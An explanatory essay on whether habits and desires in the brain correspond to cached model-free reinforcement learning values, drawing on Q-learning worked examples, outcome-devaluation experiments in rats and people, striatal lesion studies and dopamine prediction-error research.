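# Do the Brain's Habits and Desires Correspond to Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Values?

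## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take. Many of its algorithms, such as Q-learning, store a numerical estimate of how much reward usually follows each action and choose between actions by comparing these estimates. Since 2005, many neuroscientists have held that the brain also stores such estimates, and that habits consist of them. On this view, desires instead depend on knowledge of what an action will bring about.

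Drummond and Niv point out in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that people who have just moved house can easily plan a new route home from work, but may make the wrong turn and head for their old address if they are talking to a friend or listening to the radio. Presumably the driver does not want to arrive at the old house, so something other than a desire to be there produced the turn.

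One candidate is a stored value. For years, turning left at a certain junction led home, and the driver's brain kept a running estimate of how rewarding that turn was. Moving house did not lower this high estimate, because the driver has not yet turned left there since the move and found that it no longer leads home.

The other candidate is a tendency to repeat past actions, whatever their outcomes. The driver has turned left at that junction hundreds of times, and each left turn made the next one a little more likely. This requires no estimates. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes such a bias as value-free and traces the idea back more than a century in psychology. It also notes that, outside a few recent studies, the idea plays little part in current models of value-based decisions.

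People mostly repeat actions that bring reward, so everyday life rarely separates a high stored value from a strong tendency to repeat. Experiments can also fail to separate them. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, participants watched an agent on a map take the shortest path from work to home either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened, and participants predicted which way the agent would go. The experimenters reasoned that if people expect repetition to create habits, they should be more likely to expect the agent to stay on the old path after eight trips than after two. But an agent that has taken a path eight times has also got home by it eight times, so a high stored value and a strong tendency to repeat give the same prediction. The experiment tested what people believe about habits and did not need to tell the two apart. Doing so requires actions that someone has performed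 often for little reward or seldom for a lot, as well as a precise account of what a stored value is.

### Reward, value and policy

A rat in a box with a lever can illustrate the terms. The *state* is the situation as the rat perceives it, here the box with the lever within reach. The *actions* are pressing the lever and not pressing it. *Reward* is a number that the learner receives after an action and tries to increase over time, for example 1 when a food pellet drops and 0 when none does.

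The reward in this technical sense is the number, not the pellet. In a computer program, a researcher writes the rule that assigns the number, but nothing outside an animal does this for it. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, takes this problem from the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield, who call it the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation like any other, and the brain has to give that sensation a worth. How it does so is still debated. Haas assumes only that the brain's machinery does this without any judgement by the person.

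Reward is immediate, while *value* looks ahead. Haas's example is coffee. Drinking it may be rewarding in itself, and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, yet grinding has a high value because it is a step on the way to drinking. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward:

V(s) = the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the same total when the agent starts by taking action a in state s. If every press brings one pellet and the trial ends there, the correct Q-value is 1 for pressing and 0 for not pressing. The value of the state, V, depends on what the rat tends to do in it, so V is 0.5 for a rat that presses on half of the trials.

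The rat's *policy* is the rule or set of tendencies that determines which action it takes in each state. An agent can derive its policy from its Q-values, by looking them up at each choice and taking the action with the largest, perhaps occasionally trying another. Or it can store the policy directly, as a link from "box with lever" to "press", with no estimate of reward attached. An observer cannot tell which of these a well-trained rat is doing by watching it press its lever, and much of the dispute about habits concerns this difference.

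Neuroscientists call a V or a Q *cached* when the agent has built it up from experience and simply retrieves it. The agent builds it up by correcting mistakes. A *reward prediction error* is the difference between what the agent got, or now expects, and what it expected before:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state the agent lands in. The middle term lets the agent learn before any reward arrives. Haas borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday the figure drops to 60%. There is no need to wait for Saturday's weather to see that Monday's forecast was probably too high. The forecaster can lower it on Tuesday, by correcting one guess with a later and better one.

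### The Q-learning rule on one lever

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. After each action the agent changes one number:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The bracketed term is the prediction error for action values. It equals the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of this error the agent corrects in each update.

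In the lever example, α is 0.1 and each press brings a reward of 1. No state follows the press, so the γ term is zero. The rat initially expects no reward.

| Press | Q before | Prediction error | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |

Each press closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the value passes 0.9 on the twenty-second press and then continues to approach 1. The error shrinks toward zero as the value rises, and the rat learns nothing from a pellet it fully expects.

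The γ term matters when the food is more than one action away. Suppose pressing the lever now only lowers a chain, and pulling the chain brings the pellet. After three rewarded pulls, the chain has a Q-value of 0.271. The next lever press earns no reward, but it leads to a state whose best action is worth 0.271. If the lever's Q-value starts again from zero, with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the press raises it by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.271, or about 0.024. In this way, value spreads backward from the food to the things that lead to it. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks suitably over time, the Q-values converge on the best totals the agent could achieve, whatever policy it follows in the meantime.

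Two algorithms related to Q-learning are relevant to the brain. SARSA uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum Q-value, so its values account for the agent's exploratory mistakes. In actor-critic learning, a *critic* learns V(s) and computes the prediction error, while an *actor* stores action tendencies. The actor strengthens its tendency toward the latest action when the error is positive and weakens it when the error is negative. Both components learn from reward prediction errors, but the system need not contain any Q-values.

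The tendency to repeat an action can also be written as a rule in which the strength of pressing moves a tenth of the way toward 1 each time the rat presses. The strength then goes 0, 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, exactly as the Q-value did, although the rule doesn't include reward. As long as every press is rewarded, we can't use these numbers to tell a learner that tracks reward from one that counts presses. If the pellets then stop and the rat presses a fourth time, the Q-value falls to about 0.244, while the repetition strength rises to about 0.344.

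### Model-free and model-based

Everything so far is *model-free*, apart from the repetition rule. A model-free learner acquires values or action tendencies directly from the reward it experiences, without predicting what an action will bring about. A *model-based* agent predicts the outcome of an action and uses that prediction to work out the action's value. For the lever, it stores separately that pressing brings a pellet and that a pellet is currently worth 1, then calculates the value of pressing from these when it has to choose.

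The two part company when the worth of the pellet changes away from the lever. Suppose the rat has pressed twenty-two times and then, in another cage, eats some pellets and falls ill, so that a pellet is now worth 0 to it. Back in the box, the model-based calculation gives 0 straight away. The cached value still stands a little above 0.9. It can fall only through new prediction errors, which means that the rat has to press, get a pellet it does not want, and correct a tenth of the error each time. Seven such presses would bring the value below half of where it began. (This is the logic of the outcome devaluation test, the standard laboratory test for habit.)

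A model-free learner cannot just subtract the pellet from an action's value because, as Drummond and Niv explain, the cached value is a sum over everything that has tended to follow the action, and the learner does not keep the parts. A stored 0.9 might come from an ordinary pellet on nine presses out of ten, or from a treat worth 1.8 on every second press, and the learner cannot tell which from the number. It therefore cannot use the news that pellets are poisonous to adjust the value. Similarly, a driver who hears on the radio that the usual route is closed can plan around the closure, but the cached value of the usual turn does not change until the driver has sat in the queue.

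Cached values are inflexible but fast to use. Retrieving one takes a single look-up, whereas planning means searching through sequences of actions and their results, which takes more computation and produces more errors the further ahead the search goes. However, cached values need a lot of trial and error to become accurate. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, illustrate the trade-off with another drive home, in which the driver's partner has asked for toilet paper. The habitual route is quick and needs no thought, but it doesn't go near the shop.

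A model-free system can still respond to its surroundings, because its Q-values belong to particular states. Drummond and Niv note that somebody walking home out of habit still turns left at the correct intersection. The term "model-free" does not cover every process that works without a model. The repetition rule predicts no outcomes, but it falls outside model-free reinforcement learning in the usual sense because it does not learn from reward. The brain may well have other methods, such as recalling one past occasion and repeating what worked then, which Drummond and Niv think would suit a task that the agent has met only a few times.

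### Desire

Philosophers commonly identify desire by its role in producing action. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes an account on which a desire is a state that combines with belief to produce action, whether or not any particular feeling accompanies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the most widely held version, that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Someone who wants tea will put the kettle on, go to a café or ask a friend, depending on which they think is likely to get them tea. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, to attention, or to reward-based learning itself.

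Without the mention of belief, the theory would count any disposition to bring something about as a desire for it. The encyclopedia reports the standard objection that a woman with a tendency to stutter would then desire to stutter. The driver's wrong turn resembles the stutter. The driver wants to be at the new house and believes that the right-hand road leads there. If the driver learned that this road was closed, the same desire would produce a different route. The left turn toward the old house does not respond to belief in this way, and the driver makes it despite knowing that someone else lives there now.

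A Q-value seems at first more like the source of the left turn than like the desire to get home. It belongs to an action in a situation, Q(junction, left), and doesn't specify an outcome that a belief could connect with the action. This observation is the basis for the claim that cached values are habits and not desires. The claim usually has three parts, and the kinds of evidence for them are very different.

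### Three claims

1. The brain learns cached values from reward prediction errors.
2. Those values produce habits.
3. Cached values are therefore habits, and not desires.

Claim 1 is about learning, and recordings from neurons provide direct evidence about it. Claim 2 adds that the numbers in claim 1 produce the kind of behaviour that persists when its outcome has lost its worth. Kool and colleagues call the pairing of habit with model-free learning, and of goal-directed action with model-based planning, a central tenet of modern reinforcement learning theory. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), a paper on simulating everyday human behaviour, still presents the pairing as the usual way to model human control, but adds that more recent accounts question it and link habit to repetition instead.

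Claim 1 can be true while claim 2 is false. The brain might learn cached values but use them for something other than habits, such as training an actor that stores only tendencies, while habits develop through repetition. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, built a model of this general kind for people who had to press one of four keys within 600 milliseconds. Its habit controller ignores reward and scores each key by the fraction of times the person has pressed it after the same two preceding presses. The Q-values, which follow the same rule as the lever above, belong to the *goal-directed* controller. That label is disputable, because a Q-value learned this way contains no more information about outcomes than the rat's did, though the experimenters had told participants which key positions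 gave the most reward. The model is still coherent, and in it cached values drive goal-directed control rather than habits.

Claim 3 does not follow from claim 2 either. Even if cached values produce habits, concluding that they are not desires requires a further premise about what desires are, and experiments on rats cannot supply that premise alone. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* comes close to assuming it when it contrasts choosing by long-run value with choosing by one's current needs, desires and causal knowledge. Haas holds the opposite view, that to desire something just is for one's brain to assign reward or expected value to it. On that theory, the value of grinding the beans could be a desire to grind them for the sake of the coffee, even if the same value also drives a habit.

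The conclusion of claim 3 could be half right for reasons unrelated to habit. If the brain's cached values only train an actor, they do not trigger the driver's left turn, and they are not what the driver wants on the ordinary account of desire.

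## Telling habits from goal-directed actions: devaluation tests in rats and people since 1981

Testing whether cached values produce habits requires a way to tell a habit from an action done for the sake of its outcome. The dominant theories of learning in the first half of the twentieth century made no such distinction. They built on Edward Thorndike's law of effect, according to which a reward strengthens the link between a situation and the response the animal has just made in it. Once the link is strong, the situation sets off the response. The reward is not part of the link, so a rat could keep pressing a lever without knowing that pressing brings food. Clark Hull built a general theory of behaviour on these stimulus-response links in the 1940s. As *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains, psychologists often still accept the law of effect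 as the mechanism of habit learning, but no longer as a complete theory of how animals learn to act.

Edward Tolman rejected the stimulus-response theory of how rats learn. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, recount how he caricatured the theory's rats as responding "helplessly" to one stimulus after another, and proposed instead that rats learn a map of their surroundings. The best-known evidence came from rats that explored a maze without finding a reward in it. When food later appeared, they learned the way to it faster than rats new to the maze, although no reward had strengthened their earlier turns.

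Maze experiments are hard to interpret, however, because a rat may have special machinery for geometry, or may just approach places it associates with food, whether or not approaching affects what it gets. Lever experiments avoid most of these problems. In one that Dolan and Dayan describe, thirsty rats learned to press for either water or a salty solution. The experimenters later deprived them of salt and let them press without delivering anything. The rats that had earned the salty solution pressed more, so they had learned something about the salt before they needed it.

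### Making the food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, based a test on this kind of reasoning. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed the lever. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they strictly alternated within each session.

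The experimenters then paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Some rats acquired an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing, and the control rats to the free food. Every rat had been ill and had come to dislike a food from its training, so illness alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it produced nothing, a condition psychologists call extinction. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Adams and Dickinson later confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong by letting the rats work for food again.

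The test depends on withholding the food. If unpleasant pellets had dropped after each press, the law of effect could have explained the decline, since each press would have weakened the link. But these rats had never pressed the lever and got something nasty. They had learned that pressing brings the pellets and, separately, that the pellets go with illness, and they behaved as if they had put the two together. A cached value for pressing would have stayed high. (In some later experiments, which Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review, rats had to taste the food again after the illness before their lever pressing fell.)

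In 1982 Adams compared different amounts of training. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues report in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that moderately trained rats again pressed less for a food they had come to dislike, while extensively trained rats pressed as often as if they still liked it. Psychologists concluded that pressing begins as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit with practice. Hull had already asked in 1943 whether such a transition is sudden or gradual. The devaluation test is poorly suited to answering that question because it measures behavior only once, at the end of training. Moore, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior* that most people have long believed the change is gradual, without any method for tracking it as it happened.

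Practice does not always have this effect, even in rats. Adams had used a ratio schedule, which gives food after a certain number of presses, and Watson and colleagues note that later experimenters have struggled to repeat his result with such schedules. Insensitivity to devaluation appears sooner on an interval schedule, which rewards the first press after a certain time. Pressing twice as fast earns a rat twice as much food on a ratio schedule, whereas most of the extra presses earn nothing on an interval schedule. In 1985 Dickinson suggested that practice produces habits by making behaviour uniform, because a rat that always presses at the same rate no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. If so, anything else that hides the relation between pressing and food should also encourage habits.

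Rats that learn to press two levers for two different foods tend to stay goal-directed however long they train, perhaps because having a choice keeps the outcomes in mind. But *Stimulus control of habits* reports habitual pressing on two levers when each had its own signal. The rate of reward also matters, though not in a consistent direction. In 2020 Garr and colleagues found that rats ignored devaluation when food became available every 45 seconds on average, but not when it became available every 10. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* reports the reverse in rats with two levers, which ignored devaluation on a 15-second schedule but responded to it on a 90-second one. The rats on the 15-second schedule had also received more food in total, which may explain the difference.

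### Belief, desire and free pellets

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson set out two criteria for goal-directed action. According to *GOALIATH*, a paper on theories of goal-directed behaviour, the belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its action relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants that outcome. These criteria are close to the philosophers' account of desire. Filling a kettle meets both if the person knows that a full kettle leads to tea and would leave it empty if they no longer wanted tea.

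The devaluation test covers both criteria at once. A rat that presses less after the food has become unpleasant must have known that pressing brought that food, and its pressing must have depended on wanting it. A rat that keeps pressing has failed at least one of the criteria, but the test does not show which. For example, it may never have learned what the lever does. These tests also always treat the food as the outcome, so a rat that had come to enjoy pressing for its own sake would keep pressing after devaluation and appear habitual.

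Contingency degradation is a test aimed at the belief criterion. The experimenter leaves the food as attractive as ever and breaks its connection with the action. Suppose that in each second a press has a 10% chance of bringing a pellet, and a second without a press never brings one. Pressing then adds 0.1 to the chance of a pellet. The experimenter now delivers free pellets, so that a second without a press also has a 10% chance of bringing one:

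chance of a pellet with a press − chance without a press = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

Some presses are still followed by food, so according to the law of effect, pressing should keep getting stronger. But pressing no longer earns the rat any extra food, so a goal-directed rat presses less.

This is weaker evidence of outcome knowledge than devaluation. A Q-learner also stores a value for not pressing, and with enough free pellets that value will rise to match the value of pressing. It too will then lose its preference for the lever, from experience and without knowing what either option leads to. In the devaluation test the rat has no such experience to learn from. Watson and colleagues observe that most habit research in this tradition has relied on devaluation, and this difference may be one reason why.

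### Damage to the rat striatum

The striatum is a large structure beneath the cortex. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* describes two regions in its upper part. The outer (dorsolateral) region receives much of its input from sensory and motor cortex, and the inner (dorsomedial) region receives input from frontal areas. Yin and colleagues found that damage to these two regions has opposite effects on the results of the devaluation test.

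In their 2004 experiment, rats pressed a single lever for sugar on an interval schedule, and the experimenters then paired the sugar with illness. Undamaged rats kept pressing, but rats with dorsolateral damage cut back. In the 2005 experiment, rats had two levers and two rewards on ratio schedules, and they ate their fill of one reward before the test. Undamaged rats then pressed less for that reward, but rats with damage to the rear of the dorsomedial region did not. Each lesion abolished the behaviour that the other left intact, so the results can't be explained by one behaviour being more fragile, as they could if only one lesion had an effect.

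The two experiments differed in their schedules, rewards and methods of devaluation, so the procedures might still have explained the results. Gremel and Costa removed most of these differences in 2013. Their mice made essentially the same lever press for the same food in two settings, on a ratio schedule in one and an interval schedule in the other. Undamaged mice responded to devaluation only in the ratio setting. Mice with dorsomedial damage responded to it in neither setting, and mice with dorsolateral damage responded to it in both. Killcross and Coutureau had already found a similar contrast between two neighbouring areas of the rat's prefrontal cortex.

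Overtrained rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum press less after the illness treatment, whereas undamaged rats keep pressing after the same training and treatment. This shows that the treatment can work and that the training does teach rats what the lever produces. Without such evidence, continued pressing in any devaluation test could mean that the treatment was too weak or that the rat never learned about the outcome. Here, the undamaged rats keep pressing because of their dorsolateral striatum.

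The lesions do not show what that region stores, because a rat would be left to rely on its knowledge of outcomes whether it had lost a table of Q-values or a set of tendencies that had grown with repetition. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* cites evidence that disrupting dopamine in the region also prevents habits from forming, but this does not show what dopamine does there.

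### Overtraining people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that practice turns people's actions into habits too. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys at their own pace, while abstract patterns on a screen showed which key earned which of two snacks. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed, and went back to pressing without feedback about what they were earning. Only the one-day group pressed less for the snack they were full of. Over the three days, activity increased in the posterior putamen, which corresponds roughly to a rat's dorsolateral striatum.

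For years this was the only published experiment of its kind in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts, made between 2011 and 2016, to produce habits by overtraining. The team recruited at least 24 people for each group, although 16 in total would have given an 80% chance of replicating Tricomi's effect if it were as large as it had looked.

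Their first experiment used electric shocks that participants had set to be annoying but not painful. A white rectangle on the left of the screen meant that a shock to the left wrist would follow unless the participant pressed the left pedal within 750 milliseconds. A rectangle on the right worked the same way for the right wrist, and one in the middle meant no shock. Of the 74 students, 36 practised twice with each rectangle and 38 practised 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the participants that it would receive no more shocks, and showed the rectangles again. Someone with a strong habit should still have pressed the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but longer practice did not make these presses more common.

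Of the other attempts, one used loud noises instead of shocks, one used a game in which certain outcomes lost their value, and two repeated Tricomi's task. More practice made no difference in any of them. Thirty-three trials in one sitting may be too few to count as overtraining, and *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* raises the same possibility about its own failure with a fivefold increase in trials. This objection is weaker for the two attempts to replicate Tricomi's experiment.

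Pool and colleagues repeated that experiment at several sites and published the results in 2022, using a preregistered analysis. On average, people cut back on the devalued snack by about the same amount after one day of training as after three. In an exploratory analysis, about a third of the participants pressed much less for the devalued snack, while about two thirds pressed roughly as often for both snacks. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task creates habits so effectively that many people have one after a single day, so further training adds little. People who reported more worry and discontent seemed to form habits sooner. Gera and colleagues ran the experiment in a scanner, as Tricomi had, in case the stress of scanning had contributed to Tricomi's result. Their results were almost exactly the same as Pool's.

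In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer more mundane explanations that do not involve habit. Many of the participants may still have wanted the snack. They received their winnings at the end of the experiment and did not have to eat them on the spot, so someone full of chocolate could sensibly keep earning it for later. Others might have stopped eating early out of embarrassment, or pressed because sitting still was boring.

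To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. One outcome that had earned participants money during training now cost them money. They analysed data from 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three, and again the amount of training had no effect. This time most participants stopped responding for the bad outcome. Those who continued tended to be people for whom the devaluation had worked poorly, and further analysis linked continuing to misunderstood instructions. They found the same link between weak devaluation and apparent habit when they reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data.

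This fits the evidence better than instant habits do. If a day of practice created a full-strength habit, making the outcome costly should not have removed it so easily. The reanalysis was not preregistered, and a correlation cannot show why any particular person kept pressing. Still, the reanalysis makes the two thirds in Pool's study poor evidence for habit.

The ordinary devaluation test has had one success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved training out of the laboratory and into a game on participants' phones, and found that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who practised more and won more, were more likely to remain goal-directed, which is hard to reconcile with a habit that simply grows with each rewarded response. In the laboratory, contingency degradation has done no better than devaluation.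 Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a version in which responding prevented the reward, and could not detect trained habits.

### Too little time to correct a habit

People may also form habits in the laboratory but override them, since they know they are in an experiment, are told that a new phase is beginning, and have time to think. In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues limited the time participants had to think.

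Their participants learned which of four keys went with each of four symbols. Some stopped once they had learned the pairings, after at least 20 trials, and others did 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols and controlled how long people had to prepare each response. People who had trained for four days often pressed the old key when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but pressed the new one when they had longer. The briefly trained people did not make these errors.

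Luque and colleagues found traces of the same effect in 2020 without time pressure. People earned coloured diamonds whose value could change, which also changed the best response. They rarely made the old response, but after three days of training, though not after one day, they were slower when they had to make a different response.

Watson and colleagues think the design of the rewards helped. In both experiments several responses led to the same kind of outcome, either a diamond of one colour or the word "correct", whereas in Tricomi's task each key had its own snack. Sharing an outcome makes it harder to learn which response leads to what, which may have favoured stimulus-response links.

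Oh and Collins, in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, reproduced an effect of practice within a single online session. In their 2025 experiment, students steered an orange figure through a maze for 200 or 600 trials. They then learned new rules for a blue figure, which reversed the correct keys at two of the maze's arms, and finally played both figures in random order. The figure turned black before the critical choice, so students had to remember which rules applied. Between 0.5 and 1 second into the three-second response period, the 600-trial group was more biased toward the orange rules than the 200-trial group. By the end of the period, the difference had mostly disappeared.

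This result calls for caution because the analysis kept only 73 of the 143 students left after the first exclusions, as many had missed trials, failed to learn the new rules or pressed keys indiscriminately. The training effect also came mainly from the orange trials, on which long-trained players made fewer slips toward the blue rules. On blue trials they made more slips toward the orange rules, the error that most resembles driving to the old house, but that increase was not statistically reliable. In a follow-up, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found that practice still mattered without the multi-step maze, though the effect looked slightly less reliable.

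The time-pressure experiments are the best evidence that people can form habits through laboratory practice. But unlike Adams and Dickinson, Hardwick changed which key was correct without changing the value of a correct response. The old key had also earned "correct" nearly every time people pressed it, so they could have slipped back to it because it had a high value or because they had pressed it so often.

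### What a missing devaluation effect shows

In the devaluation test, researchers infer a habit when devaluing the food makes no detectable difference to how much the rat presses the lever. Watson and colleagues stress that many things can hide a difference. Animal experiments often use few subjects, so a real drop in pressing may not reach statistical significance. Because the test takes place without food, all the rats gradually stop pressing, and a difference that was clear in the first few minutes can disappear from an average over the whole session. Whether an experimenter finds a habit can therefore depend on how many minutes are analysed. Overall rates can also mix different kinds of behaviour. In 2019, Halbout and colleagues separated their rats' lever presses and found that devaluation reduced only the presses that the rat did not follow with a visit to the food tray.

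People may also persist with an action because it serves another goal. A well-known experiment found that people who regularly eat popcorn at the cinema will eat more of it there even when it is stale. The psychologist Jan De Houwer has objected that this may not be habit, since regular cinema-goers may think a film is incomplete without popcorn, fresh or not, and eat it for that reason. The objection is hard to refute in general because one can invent such a reason for almost any action. Experimenters can test it by making the outcome bad enough that continuing the action serves no plausible goal.

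Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, ran a devaluation test on actions triggered by a cue. Forty-one people played stockbrokers in a scanner. They learned which shapes went with each of three made-up currencies and, separately, which buttons earned them. Seeing a shape then made them press the button for its currency more, although they had never practised pressing that button with the shape in view. In an earlier study with popcorn and Smarties, such cues kept working after people had eaten their fill, which researchers took as a sign of a habit system insensitive to value. Eder and colleagues instead told participants that one currency had become worthless, and its shape no longer had any effect on their button presses.

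They had predicted that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area they associate with deciding when to exert control, would become more active as people held back the old response. Instead, activity fell there and in the putamen. This suggests that people were not struggling to suppress the response, and the shape seems to have stopped prompting it once the currency lost its value. Since nobody had overtrained these responses, the experiment does not show that well-practised habits would disappear too. It does show that cue-driven behaviour that persists when people are full can still stop when the outcome loses all its value. Similarly, in an experiment with lemonade, spoiling the taste abolished the cue's effect only when participants had to drink the lemonade straight after the test.

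If laboratory measures of habit all reflected one underlying tendency to form habits, people who scored high on one should score high on the others. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested this over a week, under a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. They compared six tasks, including Tricomi's and Luque's devaluation tests, a contingency degradation test and two new tasks that varied how often people made a choice. They found no evidence that the measures overlapped, and none of them tracked the habits that people reported in daily life. Unreliable tasks would also produce this result, so it does not prove that there are six kinds of habit. But we cannot assume that a person who ignores devaluation in one task will act habitually in another.

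A devaluation effect shows that the action depended, at least in part, on knowing and wanting its outcome. A habit may still be hidden, as Hardwick's participants showed when they had no time to correct themselves. When the effect is missing, the experimenter has to show separately that the outcome lost its value for that individual and that the individual knew which action produced it. The lesion experiments in rats largely do this. Most of the experiments that tried to overtrain people do not, and the apparent habits in Pool's and Gera's data at least partly reflect how much people still wanted the snack.

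## Dopamine as a reward prediction error, from the 1990s

Devaluation tests show whether an action depends on its outcome, but not whether the brain learns cached values. The main evidence that it does comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. These neurons are few, and most are in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres reach the striatum and much of the frontal cortex. By the early 1990s researchers had several reasons to connect these neurons with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, and rats will press a bar to stimulate the dopamine pathways, often choosing this over food. Drugs that block dopamine receptors make animals slower to learn to press a lever for food.

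### The recordings in monkeys

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory had spent about a decade recording single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. The neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or received a drop of fruit juice, and the burst was much the same for both. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not produce it. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) matched these recordings with a theory from reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Montague had already applied to dopamine in Montague et al. (1996).

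In one of the tasks, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons now fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light, although no sight or sound marked that moment.

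A neuron that detected juice or lights would not behave like this. In another experiment from the same laboratory, trained monkeys got the juice half a second early or late, and the neurons again fired a burst when it arrived. When the juice was late, firing also dipped at the usual time. There was no such dip after early juice, as if its arrival had cancelled the expectation.

### One trial in numbers

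The temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), gives all three results. Suppose a trial has three states: the wait before the light, the light, and the end. The juice is worth 1 and arrives on the transition from the light to the end. Let γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.1. The end has a value of 0 because nothing follows it. The wait has a value of about 0 because the light comes after long, unpredictable gaps.

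| Trial | V(light) at the start | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09 | 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Trained, but no juice | 1 | 0.9 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The error occurs at the light even though no reward arrives then, because the monkey has moved from a state of value 0 to a state of value 1. If a bell always rang before the light, the bell would gain value too, and the error would move to the bell.

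To represent a delay of a second or more, the model needs further states between the light and the juice, each with its own value. In the simplest version, the positive error then moves backward through these states over many trials, from the juice to the light. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents the time since a light came on, so they had to assume a set of states. Much of the later dispute is about such assumptions.

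They also stressed that the signal is a single number for better or worse than expected, with no details of the reward. They warned that an animal learning from this number alone might approach food when it is thirsty. Cached values have the same limitation, so the recordings looked like strong evidence that the brain learns them.

### Stimulating and silencing dopamine neurons

A dopamine burst that coincides with learning might be a by-product of it. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, using an effect called blocking. A rat that already knows that a sound predicts sugar water learns little about a light that later accompanies the sound. Even though the light is paired with the sugar many times, the rat already expects the sugar, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

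The experimenters gave rats a gene that made their dopamine neurons respond to a laser. They then used the laser to trigger a burst of firing whenever a rat received the fully expected sugar while the sound and the light were on. The next day, when the light came on alone, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than control rats did. In one control group the neurons did not respond to the laser, and in the other the laser came on between trials. The difference in time at the port was clear on the first of the three test trials and borderline over all three.

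In a second experiment, the team replaced the sugar with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest in the sound, while rats that received a burst with the water kept going to the port. When the rats got no liquid at all, the bursts again slowed the decline, and the effect lasted into the next day, when there was no stimulation. To test whether the bursts had made the sugar more attractive, the team paired them with one of two flavours of sugar water. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

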